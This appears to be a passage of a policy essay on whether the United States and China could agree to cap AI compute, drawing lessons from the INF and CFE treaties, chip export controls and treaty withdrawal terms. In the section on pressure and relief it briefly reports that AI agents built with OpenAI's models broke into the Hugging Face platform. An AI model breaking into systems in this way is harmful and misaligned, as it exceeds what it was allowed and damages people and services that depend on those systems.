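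Their argument gives both governments a reason to want a limit but does not settle who should bear more of the burden. A halt protects both countries however they divide the cuts. Suppose each government values a halt at 100 and the total burden is 120. Both would accept any division that leaves neither bearing more than 100. But if Washington values the halt at only 30, Beijing has to bear at least 90. An equal ceiling would put most of the burden on Washington, so Washington would reject it. The government that fears AI more would probably have to accept the worse terms.

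In 2026 Washington is not clearly willing to accept the larger share. In September Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also said "we have to be careful".

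He was rejecting, among other things, a proposal from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, had written that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and wanted to keep the restrictions on chip sales. He wants to slow down while staying ahead, so an equal ceiling on chips would fit his plan badly. An equal cap on training runs would fit it better, because the United States would keep its larger stock of chips.

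Some other Americans are closer to MIRI's position. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared it and said Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In the passages VOA quotes, Wang asked researchers to depart from the "default path" but did not call for a pause or a ban.

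If a president agreed to an equal ceiling as a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. The ceiling would meet Henry Jackson's requirement that a treaty not hold the United States below the other side. Opponents would probably object to the American cuts, as Soviet critics of the INF Treaty objected to theirs, and they would have a stronger case than the Soviet critics did because China would give up no weapons in exchange.

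The companies that own the chips would object too. The administration has recently been willing to act against a large company's interests, but that may not carry over to a compute cap. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that November's new limits on chip exports could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had enough other demand to make up the loss. A cap on American compute would take away much of that other demand.

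### A cap that keeps China behind

Under a freeze or an equal percentage cut, China would accept having less compute than the United States for as long as the agreement lasted. It would benefit substantially from a freeze, which would stop an American build-up many times larger than its own. But it would lose its chance to catch up, which Chinese officials seem to value highly.

Beijing's response to Amodei's essay is the clearest recent example. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions targeting China". A senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The same month, China's commerce ministry rejected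 American complaints about distillation and said Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

These statements show how Beijing reacts when an American proposes both to slow AI and to keep chips from China. Nobody had offered Beijing a slowdown with equal limits, or one with relief from export controls, so the same officials might respond differently to such an offer.

China's own proposals include safety. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for AI to remain "under human control", according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. He also asked for a "fair and non-discriminatory environment for technological development" and opposed protectionism. A rule that gave both countries the same right to build would fit that language better than a freeze at a ratio of 14 to 1, which would contradict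 it. Salib's view that Beijing will refuse permanent second place is consistent with what these officials have said.

Beijing might still accept a worse position if it feared American AI as much as Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II. McGuire thinks this could happen. So far, though, Chinese officials have publicly complained mostly about being held back and have said much less about being attacked.

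Xi would not face a vote like the one in the Senate, so the main obstacle in China is probably the leadership's own policy. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, says that self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal of the Communist Party since 2020. It also says that the party has won support at home by presenting China as a country that refuses to bow to foreign powers. A leader who had asked companies to put up with worse chips in order to catch up would have trouble explaining why they should now stop trying. The military has its own interest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that it has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

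### China's refusal to join the INF Treaty

China has already turned down an equal ban that would have fallen mostly on its own forces. It was never bound by the INF Treaty and built a large force of ground-launched missiles in the ranges that Washington and Moscow had given up. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then head of U.S. Pacific Command, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member, and warned that the treaty had left the United States without comparable weapons in the region.

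At a conference in Munich in February 2019, as the treaty was collapsing, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, urged China to join arms control talks. Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese foreign policy official, replied there that China opposed extending the INF Treaty to other countries. He said China's missiles were for defense and threatened no one. That August, Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, also ruled out three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, because their arsenals were so much larger than China's.

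China would have had the same formal duty as everyone else, but it would have had to destroy nearly all its land-based missiles, while the United States had none left to destroy. In return, the United States would have promised not to deploy new missiles of this kind in Asia. American missiles on ships and aircraft near China would have stayed.

Beijing's refusal therefore shows that it will not accept an equal rule when it bears almost the whole burden and gets little in return, not that it rejects equal limits in general. China belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is openly unequal but recognizes China as one of five nuclear powers.

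Chinese officials still defend their nuclear forces in similar terms. In CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026), Guo says China has a defensive strategy and keeps its nuclear capabilities at a minimum level. Applied to compute, Fu's argument would be that the country with far more should make cuts before anyone limits the country with less. An equal ceiling would require the larger country to cut first, while a freeze would limit the smaller country without requiring the larger one to cut.

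McGuire also attributes China's attitude to the views of its leading military strategists. He writes that they see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to Soviet decline. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia arms control policy in Trump's first term, but his claim is hard to check because he does not name the strategists.

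This view is only partly persuasive as history. The Soviet economy was slowing long before 1987, and the INF Treaty removed the American missiles that Soviet leaders feared most. The SS-23 supports these strategists' view better, because Gorbachev got little in return for it at the time. If Chinese officers do hold this view, an American who cites the INF Treaty as a model of a fair bargain may make them more suspicious.

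### What Washington has to trade

China would need something in return for accepting any deal that kept it behind, most obviously access to American chips. The record since late 2025 suggests that Beijing values some kinds of access much less than Washington assumed.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100 but more memory. The rules that followed included a 25 percent tariff and testing in the United States. They also limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington had in effect set an unequal limit on Chinese purchases of this type of chip without Beijing's agreement.

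The limit hardly mattered, because few of the chips arrived. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July an American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal". Beijing had its own licensing system, under which ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

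By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures come from Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The chips in Hong Kong have about 60 percent as much peak computing power as all the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping this generation of chips to China and did not explain why.

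Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders from the Chinese". The chips in Hong Kong suggest that the companies wanted to buy, but their government held them back. Either way, Washington cannot expect much in return for a product that Beijing turns down when it is for sale. Beijing may be refusing the H200 in the hope of a better offer, but its efforts to promote domestic chips are a simpler explanation.

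Beijing did not stop Chinese companies from renting compute, and they used a lot of it. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The November rule blocks most of this access. It also applies to existing arrangements, so companies that already lease significant capacity to Chinese customers have until February to obtain an American license or drop those customers. The rule exempts chips that run recommendation systems for shops and social media. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

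Miller, a historian of the chip industry, recalls in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that some analysts had seen rented compute as a source of leverage if China came to depend on it. Washington has now used part of that leverage without asking for anything in return. It could still recover some by offering licenses in exchange for verified limits.

| What Washington could offer | What it is probably worth to Beijing | Could Washington take it back? |
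|---|---|---|
| More H200s | Little, since Beijing has held back about 600,000 | No, once China has the chips |
| Newer Nvidia chips | More, because China has nothing as good | No, once China has the chips |
| Licenses to rent compute abroad | Up to about a quarter of China's AI compute | Yes, by withdrawing the licenses |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Probably the most, because China could make better chips itself | Only in part, by stopping repairs and spare parts |

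One advantage of compensating China with rented compute is that the United States could order the data centers to cut off their Chinese customers if Beijing expelled inspectors. Beijing would see this as a weakness, since it would be accepting lasting limits in return for something Washington could cancel at any time. It would probably ask for machines or chips instead. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the Chinese telecom analyst Xiang Ligang names the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as a remaining bottleneck.

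Washington may not be able to keep up the pressure either. The Commerce Department announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. It adds that the rule appears to extend the department's authority, since the department had previously advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing power as a service. A company that loses its Chinese customers may well challenge that extension in court.

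China has some leverage of its own. Its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the rule. Andrade notes that China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has restricted their export before.

### Pressure first or relief first

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's position. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps to an agreement. It could tighten them until China falls so far behind that it wants limits. Or it could wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change minds, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did before the first US-Soviet agreements of 1963. He recommends tighter controls, which he writes could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then value even modest limits on American AI. He also expects that China would be more likely to comply, for fear that superior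 American models would catch it cheating.

The INF story gives this some support, since Moscow refused to go to zero until American missiles were in Europe. But when NATO decided on that deployment in 1979, it also said what it would accept in return for canceling it. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the AI dialogue, so Beijing could not bargain for relief from them. The exchange he has in mind for later is also smaller than the one in 1987, when Reagan gave up every Pershing II. McGuire mentions only "modest constraints" on American AI.

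Using controls to push Beijing to negotiate would also make an equal ceiling harder for Washington to accept. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they rent abroad and American compute stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise by about a third. American companies might also take over some of the chips that Chinese companies had rented. A ceiling near China's level would then require a larger American cut, so this strategy leads more naturally to a freeze or a cap on training runs.

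Andrade doubts that economic pressure works at all on an issue like this. The essay takes three conditions from the political scientist William Norris: the target must need the trade more than the country applying pressure does, it must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. Andrade thinks that American tariffs and export controls met none of them, and that the controls convinced Chinese officials they should never depend on another country for critical technology. The H200s in Hong Kong fit that account. Advanced chips may come closer than ordinary goods to meeting the first two conditions because Nvidia is so far ahead, but a demand that China stay behind permanently would clearly fail the third.

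Those who favor relief in return for limits argue that Washington already has plenty of leverage but too little trust. They think removing some controls would repair part of the damage, even if it did not restore relations to what they were before 2022. Supporters of the controls answer that a country should give up its advantage as part of an agreement, not before it. Relief in small installments, each tied to a verified Chinese step, would meet their main objection, so the two positions are closer than they sound. This approach would not satisfy McGuire, who doubts that anyone could verify Chinese compliance.

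Events in 2026 slightly support McGuire's third path, which he would rather not rely on. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and withheld it from the public. In July, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the platform Hugging Face, and in September the two governments agreed on an incident channel. Neither the April announcement nor the July break-in was nearly as serious as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and neither led to a limit on compute. But shared alarm seems to have advanced the talks more than chip policy has.

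The November rule will be a better test of the pressure strategy. Xi still met Trump three days later and, by Bessent's account, reached the understanding on military decisions, which suggests that Beijing can separate chips from talks that require no concessions from it. The rule's effect on talks that do require concessions will take longer to appear. The *Global Times* article cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Xiang agreed that the gap "could persist for quite some time", but said that China could match or beat the United States at making useful models cheap. If Chinese leaders judge the race that way, a longer American lead at the frontier may worry them less than McGuire expects.

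Washington was preparing further restrictions at the end of November. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said controls would tighten if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expected both parties to support legislation on chip exports in the next Congress. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president may need its consent before offering to trade some of them for Chinese limits.

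## Whether an unequal burden can last

If Washington and Beijing accepted a limit, later leaders who had no part in the bargain would have to keep it. In 1991, Gorbachev's government finished destroying the missiles that the INF Treaty banned. Vladimir Putin, who inherited the ban, called it one-sided disarmament, and by August 2025 neither Russia nor the United States accepted any limit on these weapons.

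### From complaint to collapse

Russian leaders were complaining about the INF Treaty by 2000. Mizin (2018) writes in *Saving the INF Treaty* that Putin and several senior officers warned that year that Russia might leave it if the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses. They called the INF Treaty a "relic of the Cold War" that denied Russia weapons many other countries had. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but Russia stayed in the INF Treaty. Russia raised the INF Treaty again in 2007, along with missile defense, American bases in Romania and Bulgaria, and Kosovo. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Would Re-Write or Kill CFE Treaty* interpreted this as an attempt to win at least one trade. In June 2013 Putin told representatives of the arms industry that giving up the missiles banned by the treaty had been "questionable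 at best".

In July 2014 Barack Obama accused Russia of violating the treaty. According to Mizin, Washington pointed to two other missiles before it settled on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. In December 2017 American officials gave the Russians a serial number and the date and place of a launch. The Russians replied that the launch fell under Article VII's exception for testing sea- and air-launched missiles on land. That exception is hard to police, because a developer could demonstrate a missile's range from a fixed launcher and later put the missile on a truck. If Russia had tested the missile from an Iskander-M, a mobile launcher already in service, admitting the violation would have meant destroying every launcher of that type.

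Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's 9M729 missile and China's growing arsenal. After the withdrawal took effect in August 2019, Putin promised not to deploy missiles the treaty had banned in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025). In 2020 Putin offered inspections in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, in exchange for inspections of American missile defense sites in Romania and Poland. The United States was willing to discuss transparency, but it broke off the wider talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

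Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*, said the reason was that American missiles were on their way to Europe and the Asia-Pacific. One of its examples was Typhon, a ground launcher that the US Army had taken to the Philippines and Australia for exercises. Typhon uses a version of a launcher from American warships and can fire the Tomahawk, which the treaty had allowed at sea but banned on land. But three days before the moratorium ended, Putin had already announced serial production of the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that Russia had fired at Ukraine.

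### What Putin objected to

Putin made his best-known complaint about the treaty on 19 October 2017 at the Valdai Club, a yearly conference in Russia. MEMRI's translation, *Putin At The Valdai International Discussion Club Conclave Part II* (2017), quotes him calling the treaty "unilateral disarmament for the Soviet side", because it covered land-based missiles while the United States kept missiles on ships and aircraft. He said Russia now had both kinds too, and gave a range of 1,400 kilometers for the Kalibr, a cruise missile that Russian ships and submarines carry, and 4,500 kilometers for an air-launched system. "We believe that we have only balanced out the situation," he said.

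Putin was blunter on 18 December 2018, when the United States was about to leave the treaty. "God only knows why the Soviet administration agreed to this kind of unilateral disarmament," he told defense officials, according to Interfax's *Putin describes INF Treaty as unilateral disarmament of USSR*. He also said that the Soviet Union had no sea- or air-launched missiles at the time.

The United States destroyed 846 missiles, so the disarmament was not unilateral. Putin's claim about aircraft is also wrong, because Soviet bombers had carried a long-range cruise missile, the Kh-55, since the mid-1980s. He had a better case on sea-launched missiles, where the American Tomahawk was well ahead.

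Neither statement mentions that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States. Putin objected that the United States could keep its sea- and air-launched missiles, but by his own account Russia had caught up before the treaty collapsed. At Valdai he said that Russia might have been tempted to cheat if it still had no such missiles. His complaint is therefore good evidence of resentment, but it does little to explain why the treaty ended when it did.

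### What ended the missile ban

The unequal cuts are the least likely cause of the treaty's end. Both countries had finished them by mid-1991, and the treaty lasted another 28 years. The United States, which formally withdrew, had destroyed fewer missiles than the Soviet Union.

The ban on new missiles was a continuing burden, and how heavy it was depended on what other countries built. Russia complained about those countries in 2000, and Admiral Harris made a similar complaint to Congress about China in 2017. Mizin writes that Moscow and Washington repeatedly supported extending the ban to all nuclear states, although this would have eliminated nearly all the missiles of China and many other Asian and Middle Eastern countries. Those countries had little reason to agree. Geography made the ban harder on Russia, which has several missile-armed states within range, than on the United States,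 which was worried mainly about its forces and allies in the Pacific.

New technology gave both sides more to argue about. Russia said that American attack drones matched the treaty's description of a cruise missile, that the United States was using banned types of missile as targets in tests, and that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks. Washington denied the last charge, saying that the land launchers differed visibly from those on ships. Mizin thought that experts could settle these disputes by agreeing on new definitions and visiting each other's sites, as long as both governments wanted to. If he was right, new technology did not cause the treaty's collapse.

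By then the two governments mostly did not want to. Mizin doubts that Russia violated the treaty deliberately and suspects brinkmanship, perhaps to soften the American position on missile defense. That is hard to reconcile with Liang's account of a 2019 report that Russia had deployed four battalions of 9M729s, a large deployment if the aim was only to bargain. A simpler explanation is that the Russian military wanted the missile and Russia's leaders no longer thought the treaty was worth the restraint. Other countries' missiles and poor relations with Washington made that judgment easier.

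The unequal cuts of 1987 may still have contributed indirectly to the treaty's collapse. Many Russians saw the treaty as a Soviet mistake, and it had few defenders in Moscow when they were needed. But nobody can tell whether more equal cuts would have saved it.

### Tanks, aircraft and equal ceilings

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) is a useful check because it set equal ceilings above zero, as a compute cap probably would. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it on 19 November 1990. It let each alliance keep the same number of heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, although the Pact started with far more. The Congressional Budget Office calculated the required cuts in a memorandum printed after the chief American negotiator's *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*.

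| | Ceiling for each alliance | Warsaw Pact had to cut | NATO had to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,191 (40%) | 3,615 (16%) |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 12,949 (30%) | 0 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 6,953 (26%) | 118 (1%) |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 1,572 (19%) | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 78,800 | 34,665 | 3,733 |

The ratio is more than 9 to 1, far more lopsided than in the INF Treaty. (The NATO column leaves out East German weapons, which came under NATO control when Germany united just before the signing.)

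The actual reductions were more even. Between July 1992 and November 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the eastern countries' holdings fell by 37,482 weapons and NATO's by 27,372. Half of NATO's reduction was in Germany, which had taken over East Germany's arsenal. The United States, which was bringing forces home anyway, accounted for another 8,128 weapons. Russia also cut more than it had to because it was short of money.

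NATO members could avoid destroying much of their surplus by giving it to allies that were below their own limits. The United States transferred 1,994 tanks to Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal and destroyed only 639, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. A compute treaty with a shared ceiling for each country and its allies would allow the same kind of transfer, and chips are easier to ship than tanks.

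The Soviet Union softened its cuts by moving large numbers of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, before the signing. It also declared that three of its army-style divisions belonged to the navy, which would have exempted about 3,500 weapons. No other signatory accepted this, and the United States delayed ratification. In June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals. Russia and Kazakhstan finished that work in 2003.

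### When one alliance disappeared

The Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance on 1 April 1991, less than five months after the signing. In 1988 its ground forces in central Europe had been about 1.5 times as strong as NATO's by the Congressional Budget Office's measure. With the treaty in force, NATO's would be 1.7 times as strong as those of the Soviet Union alone. Later that year the Soviet Union broke up, and eight of its successor states divided its allowance.

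The CFE ceilings were still equal for the two original groups, but the groups no longer matched the real alliances. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports that in January 2007 the 22 NATO members in the treaty were allowed 101,697 weapons and had 61,281, while Russia was allowed 28,216 and had 23,266. NATO's combined limit was therefore 3.6 times Russia's.

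Russia was almost 5,000 weapons below its overall limit, but it objected to the flank limits, which restricted how much equipment it could keep in the north and south of its own territory. The parties loosened the flank limits in 1996, but from 1999, when it was reinforcing its troops in Chechnya, Russia exceeded even the new ones.

In 1999 the parties agreed to replace the two group ceilings with a limit for each country. All 30 had to ratify this change, and only four did. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when the new terms were signed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004. They had no limits, because the original treaty had no procedure for admitting new parties. Russia called this "a legal black hole" on its border (Lachowski 2008, *Conventional arms control*).

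On 26 April 2007 Putin proposed suspending the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and on 12 December Russia did so. It stopped sending data and accepting inspections, and said that it was no longer bound by the limits but had no plans to build up its forces. Its conditions for returning included lower limits for NATO to offset the alliance's expansion. Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, seven months after Finland joined NATO, and NATO's members suspended the treaty a month later.

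In a statement that November, *On the reaction of Western States to Russia's withdrawal from the Treaty*, the Russian delegate Zhdanova (2023) recalled that Russia had cut more weapons and hosted more inspections than any other party. She offered this as proof of good faith. The reasons she gave for leaving were NATO's expansion and its refusal to ratify the new terms.

Russia's stated reasons may have been pretexts. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) notes a suspicion at the time that Russia was really responding to American plans for missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic. By 2023 Russia was also fighting a large war in the treaty area. But the timing supports part of its account. Russia completed most of its cuts in the 1990s, when it was weakest, and turned against the treaty after the alliances around it had changed.

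The CFE ceilings were also easy to keep for a reason that would not apply to a compute cap. After the Cold War, most European governments wanted fewer tanks, and the parties together cut almost 18,000 more weapons than the treaty required.

### A ceiling on something that grows

After 1991 the United States and Russia had no more INF missiles to destroy, but a compute ceiling would take more from the larger side every year. Suppose an equal ceiling of 28 million H100-equivalents had applied from the end of 2025, and that stocks would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year from 14 million in the United States and 1 million in China. The United States would be forgoing about 8 million after one year, 67 million after two, and 218 million after three, which is almost 16 times its starting stock. China would still be under the ceiling and forgoing nothing. Growth may well slow, but even at half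 that pace an American president would have to defend a larger sacrifice each year.

Better algorithms would make that defense harder. As they eroded the cap, the United States would be giving up more compute for less protection.

A cap stated in H100-equivalents would stay the same as chips improved, but it would become easier to break unnoticed. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents takes about 26,000 Nvidia chips of average 2026 performance, and would take half as many if the next generation were twice as powerful. The unit would also become outdated, because it measures 8-bit arithmetic and newer chips increasingly gain their speed from 4-bit arithmetic. The parties could then argue about the unit as Moscow and Washington argued about drones.

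Under an equal ceiling, new Chinese chip factories would help China fill its allowance, and the United States would lose its lead sooner than expected. Under a freeze, China could install the chips they made only as replacements. It would then give up more by complying with the freeze, just as it became better able to break out.

Countries outside the deal could undermine any of these caps, as other countries' missiles undermined the INF Treaty. About 18 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is located in these countries, compared with 72 percent in the United States. If both parties froze their stocks and these countries' compute grew 2.6-fold a year, they would overtake the United States in about a year and a half. Washington could make this less likely by refusing to sell them chips, most of which would have to come from Nvidia and other American designers. It had no such control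 over Chinese or Pakistani missiles. Beijing would then depend on American export policy to keep the agreement useful, while Nvidia, having lost part of its home market, would be pressing to sell abroad.

### Reviews, adjustments and exits

**Review dates** let a dissatisfied party raise its complaint before it withdraws. The CFE parties held review conferences in 1996, 2001 and 2006. The first relaxed the flank limits, but at the third, Russia failed to get the new national limits applied provisionally. A compute cap would need reviews at least once a year. Five years would be much too long, because a stock that grows 2.6-fold a year grows more than a hundredfold in that time.

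The treaty would also have to state what happens if a review ends in deadlock. If the old limit continues, the side it holds back needs the other's consent to change it, so China could hold the United States to an equal ceiling, or the United States could hold China to a freeze. If the limit lapses instead, the side that wants to grow can escape it by refusing to agree. Because the rule determines which side needs the other's consent, the negotiators would probably fight over it as hard as over the size of the limit.

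**Adjustable ceilings** could change by a formula in the original text, which would avoid the fate of the 1999 agreement. But the formula affects how long the burden stays one-sided:

years when only the larger side is held back = ln(ratio of starting stocks) ÷ ln(yearly growth of stocks ÷ yearly growth of ceiling)

The table applies this to a ceiling that starts at 28 million, with the same stocks and growth as before.

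| What the ceiling does each year | United States reaches it after | China reaches it after | Only the United States is held back for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third | 4 months | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Stays the same | 9 months | 3.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Doubles | 2.6 years | 12.7 years | 10.1 years |

A rising ceiling would restrain American growth less, but it would leave the United States as the only restrained party for ten years, which is a long time to keep the Senate's support. A ceiling that fell each year to a third of its previous level, to offset a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, would restrain China much sooner. After that, both countries would have to shut down two-thirds of their remaining compute every year. Those terms may be fairer in principle, but perhaps no government could accept them.

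Withdrawal terms determine how much warning each side gets before the other leaves. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. Under Article XIX of the CFE Treaty, a departing party had to give 150 days' notice and describe "extraordinary events" that had jeopardized its "supreme interests". Hollis points out that no outside body could judge those reasons, so in practice each country decided for itself.

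A long notice period for withdrawal would favor whichever side needs more time to rebuild. At present that is China, because Nvidia makes 26 times as much computing power a year as Huawei. Under an equal ceiling, Washington would want a short period so that it could recover its lead quickly, and Beijing would want a long one. Neither could rely on the notice period alone, because the other could order chips before giving notice and restart idle ones on the day the treaty ended.

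A compute treaty should also specify whether a party can suspend it. The CFE Treaty did not provide for suspension, but Russia suspended it anyway and took no part in inspections for nearly 16 years without formally leaving. Russian law let the president suspend such a treaty, but not end it, without first asking parliament. Under international law, a suspending country should not obstruct a later return to the treaty, but Hollis finds it unclear whether this rule bars the country from exceeding the treaty's limits. For compute, even a year of suspension could make the old ceiling meaningless. Drafters could limit suspension to 30 days and require inspections to continue during it.

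Finally, a treaty needs a way for other countries to join and a way to move an ally from one side's total to the other's. The CFE Treaty had no usable provision for either, and Russia cited both gaps when it suspended its participation.

### Early signs of trouble

Several warnings appeared years before Russia stopped complying. Either country could bear the heavier burden in a compute deal, so the last column applies to both.

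| Sign | In the two treaties | Possible form under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings move out of reach | Soviet weapons sent east of the Urals, 1990 | Companies build in countries outside the deal |
| New claims of exemption | Army units that Moscow called naval, 1990 | Commercial data centers that become "military" |
| "Temporary" breaches | Russian flank forces, late 1990s | Old chips that stay on after their replacements arrive |
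| Comparisons with outsiders | Russian warnings about other countries' missiles, 2000 | Complaints about growth in the Gulf or Europe |
| Links to other disputes | Missile defense, and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova | Chip exports or Taiwan |
| Leaders disown the bargain | Putin in 2013, 2017 and 2018 | A new president blames a predecessor |
| Counter-accusations | Drones, target missiles and launchers | Quarrels over which chips count |
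| Data and inspections stop | Russia, December 2007 | Late or missing chip declarations |

Both the burdened side and NATO's governments sent these signals. NATO's governments made the link to Georgia and Moldova, and that link helped block the one change that might have addressed Russia's main complaints.

Official reassurances were a poor guide to whether the treaty would last. Putin promised at Valdai that Russia would comply for as long as its partners did, minutes after calling the treaty unilateral disarmament. By then, more than three years had passed since Washington accused Russia of breaking it. Some warnings were false alarms, or at least very early ones. For example, Russia broke the flank limits of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty for years but stayed within its overall ceiling.

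Warning times varied widely. Russia first threatened to leave the INF Treaty nineteen years before it ended, but less than eight months passed between Putin's speech of April 2007 and the last CFE data. At the recent rate, stocks of AI chips could grow by almost 90 percent in eight months. Inspectors of a compute cap would therefore need declarations about once a month, and their governments would have to respond to the first missing one.
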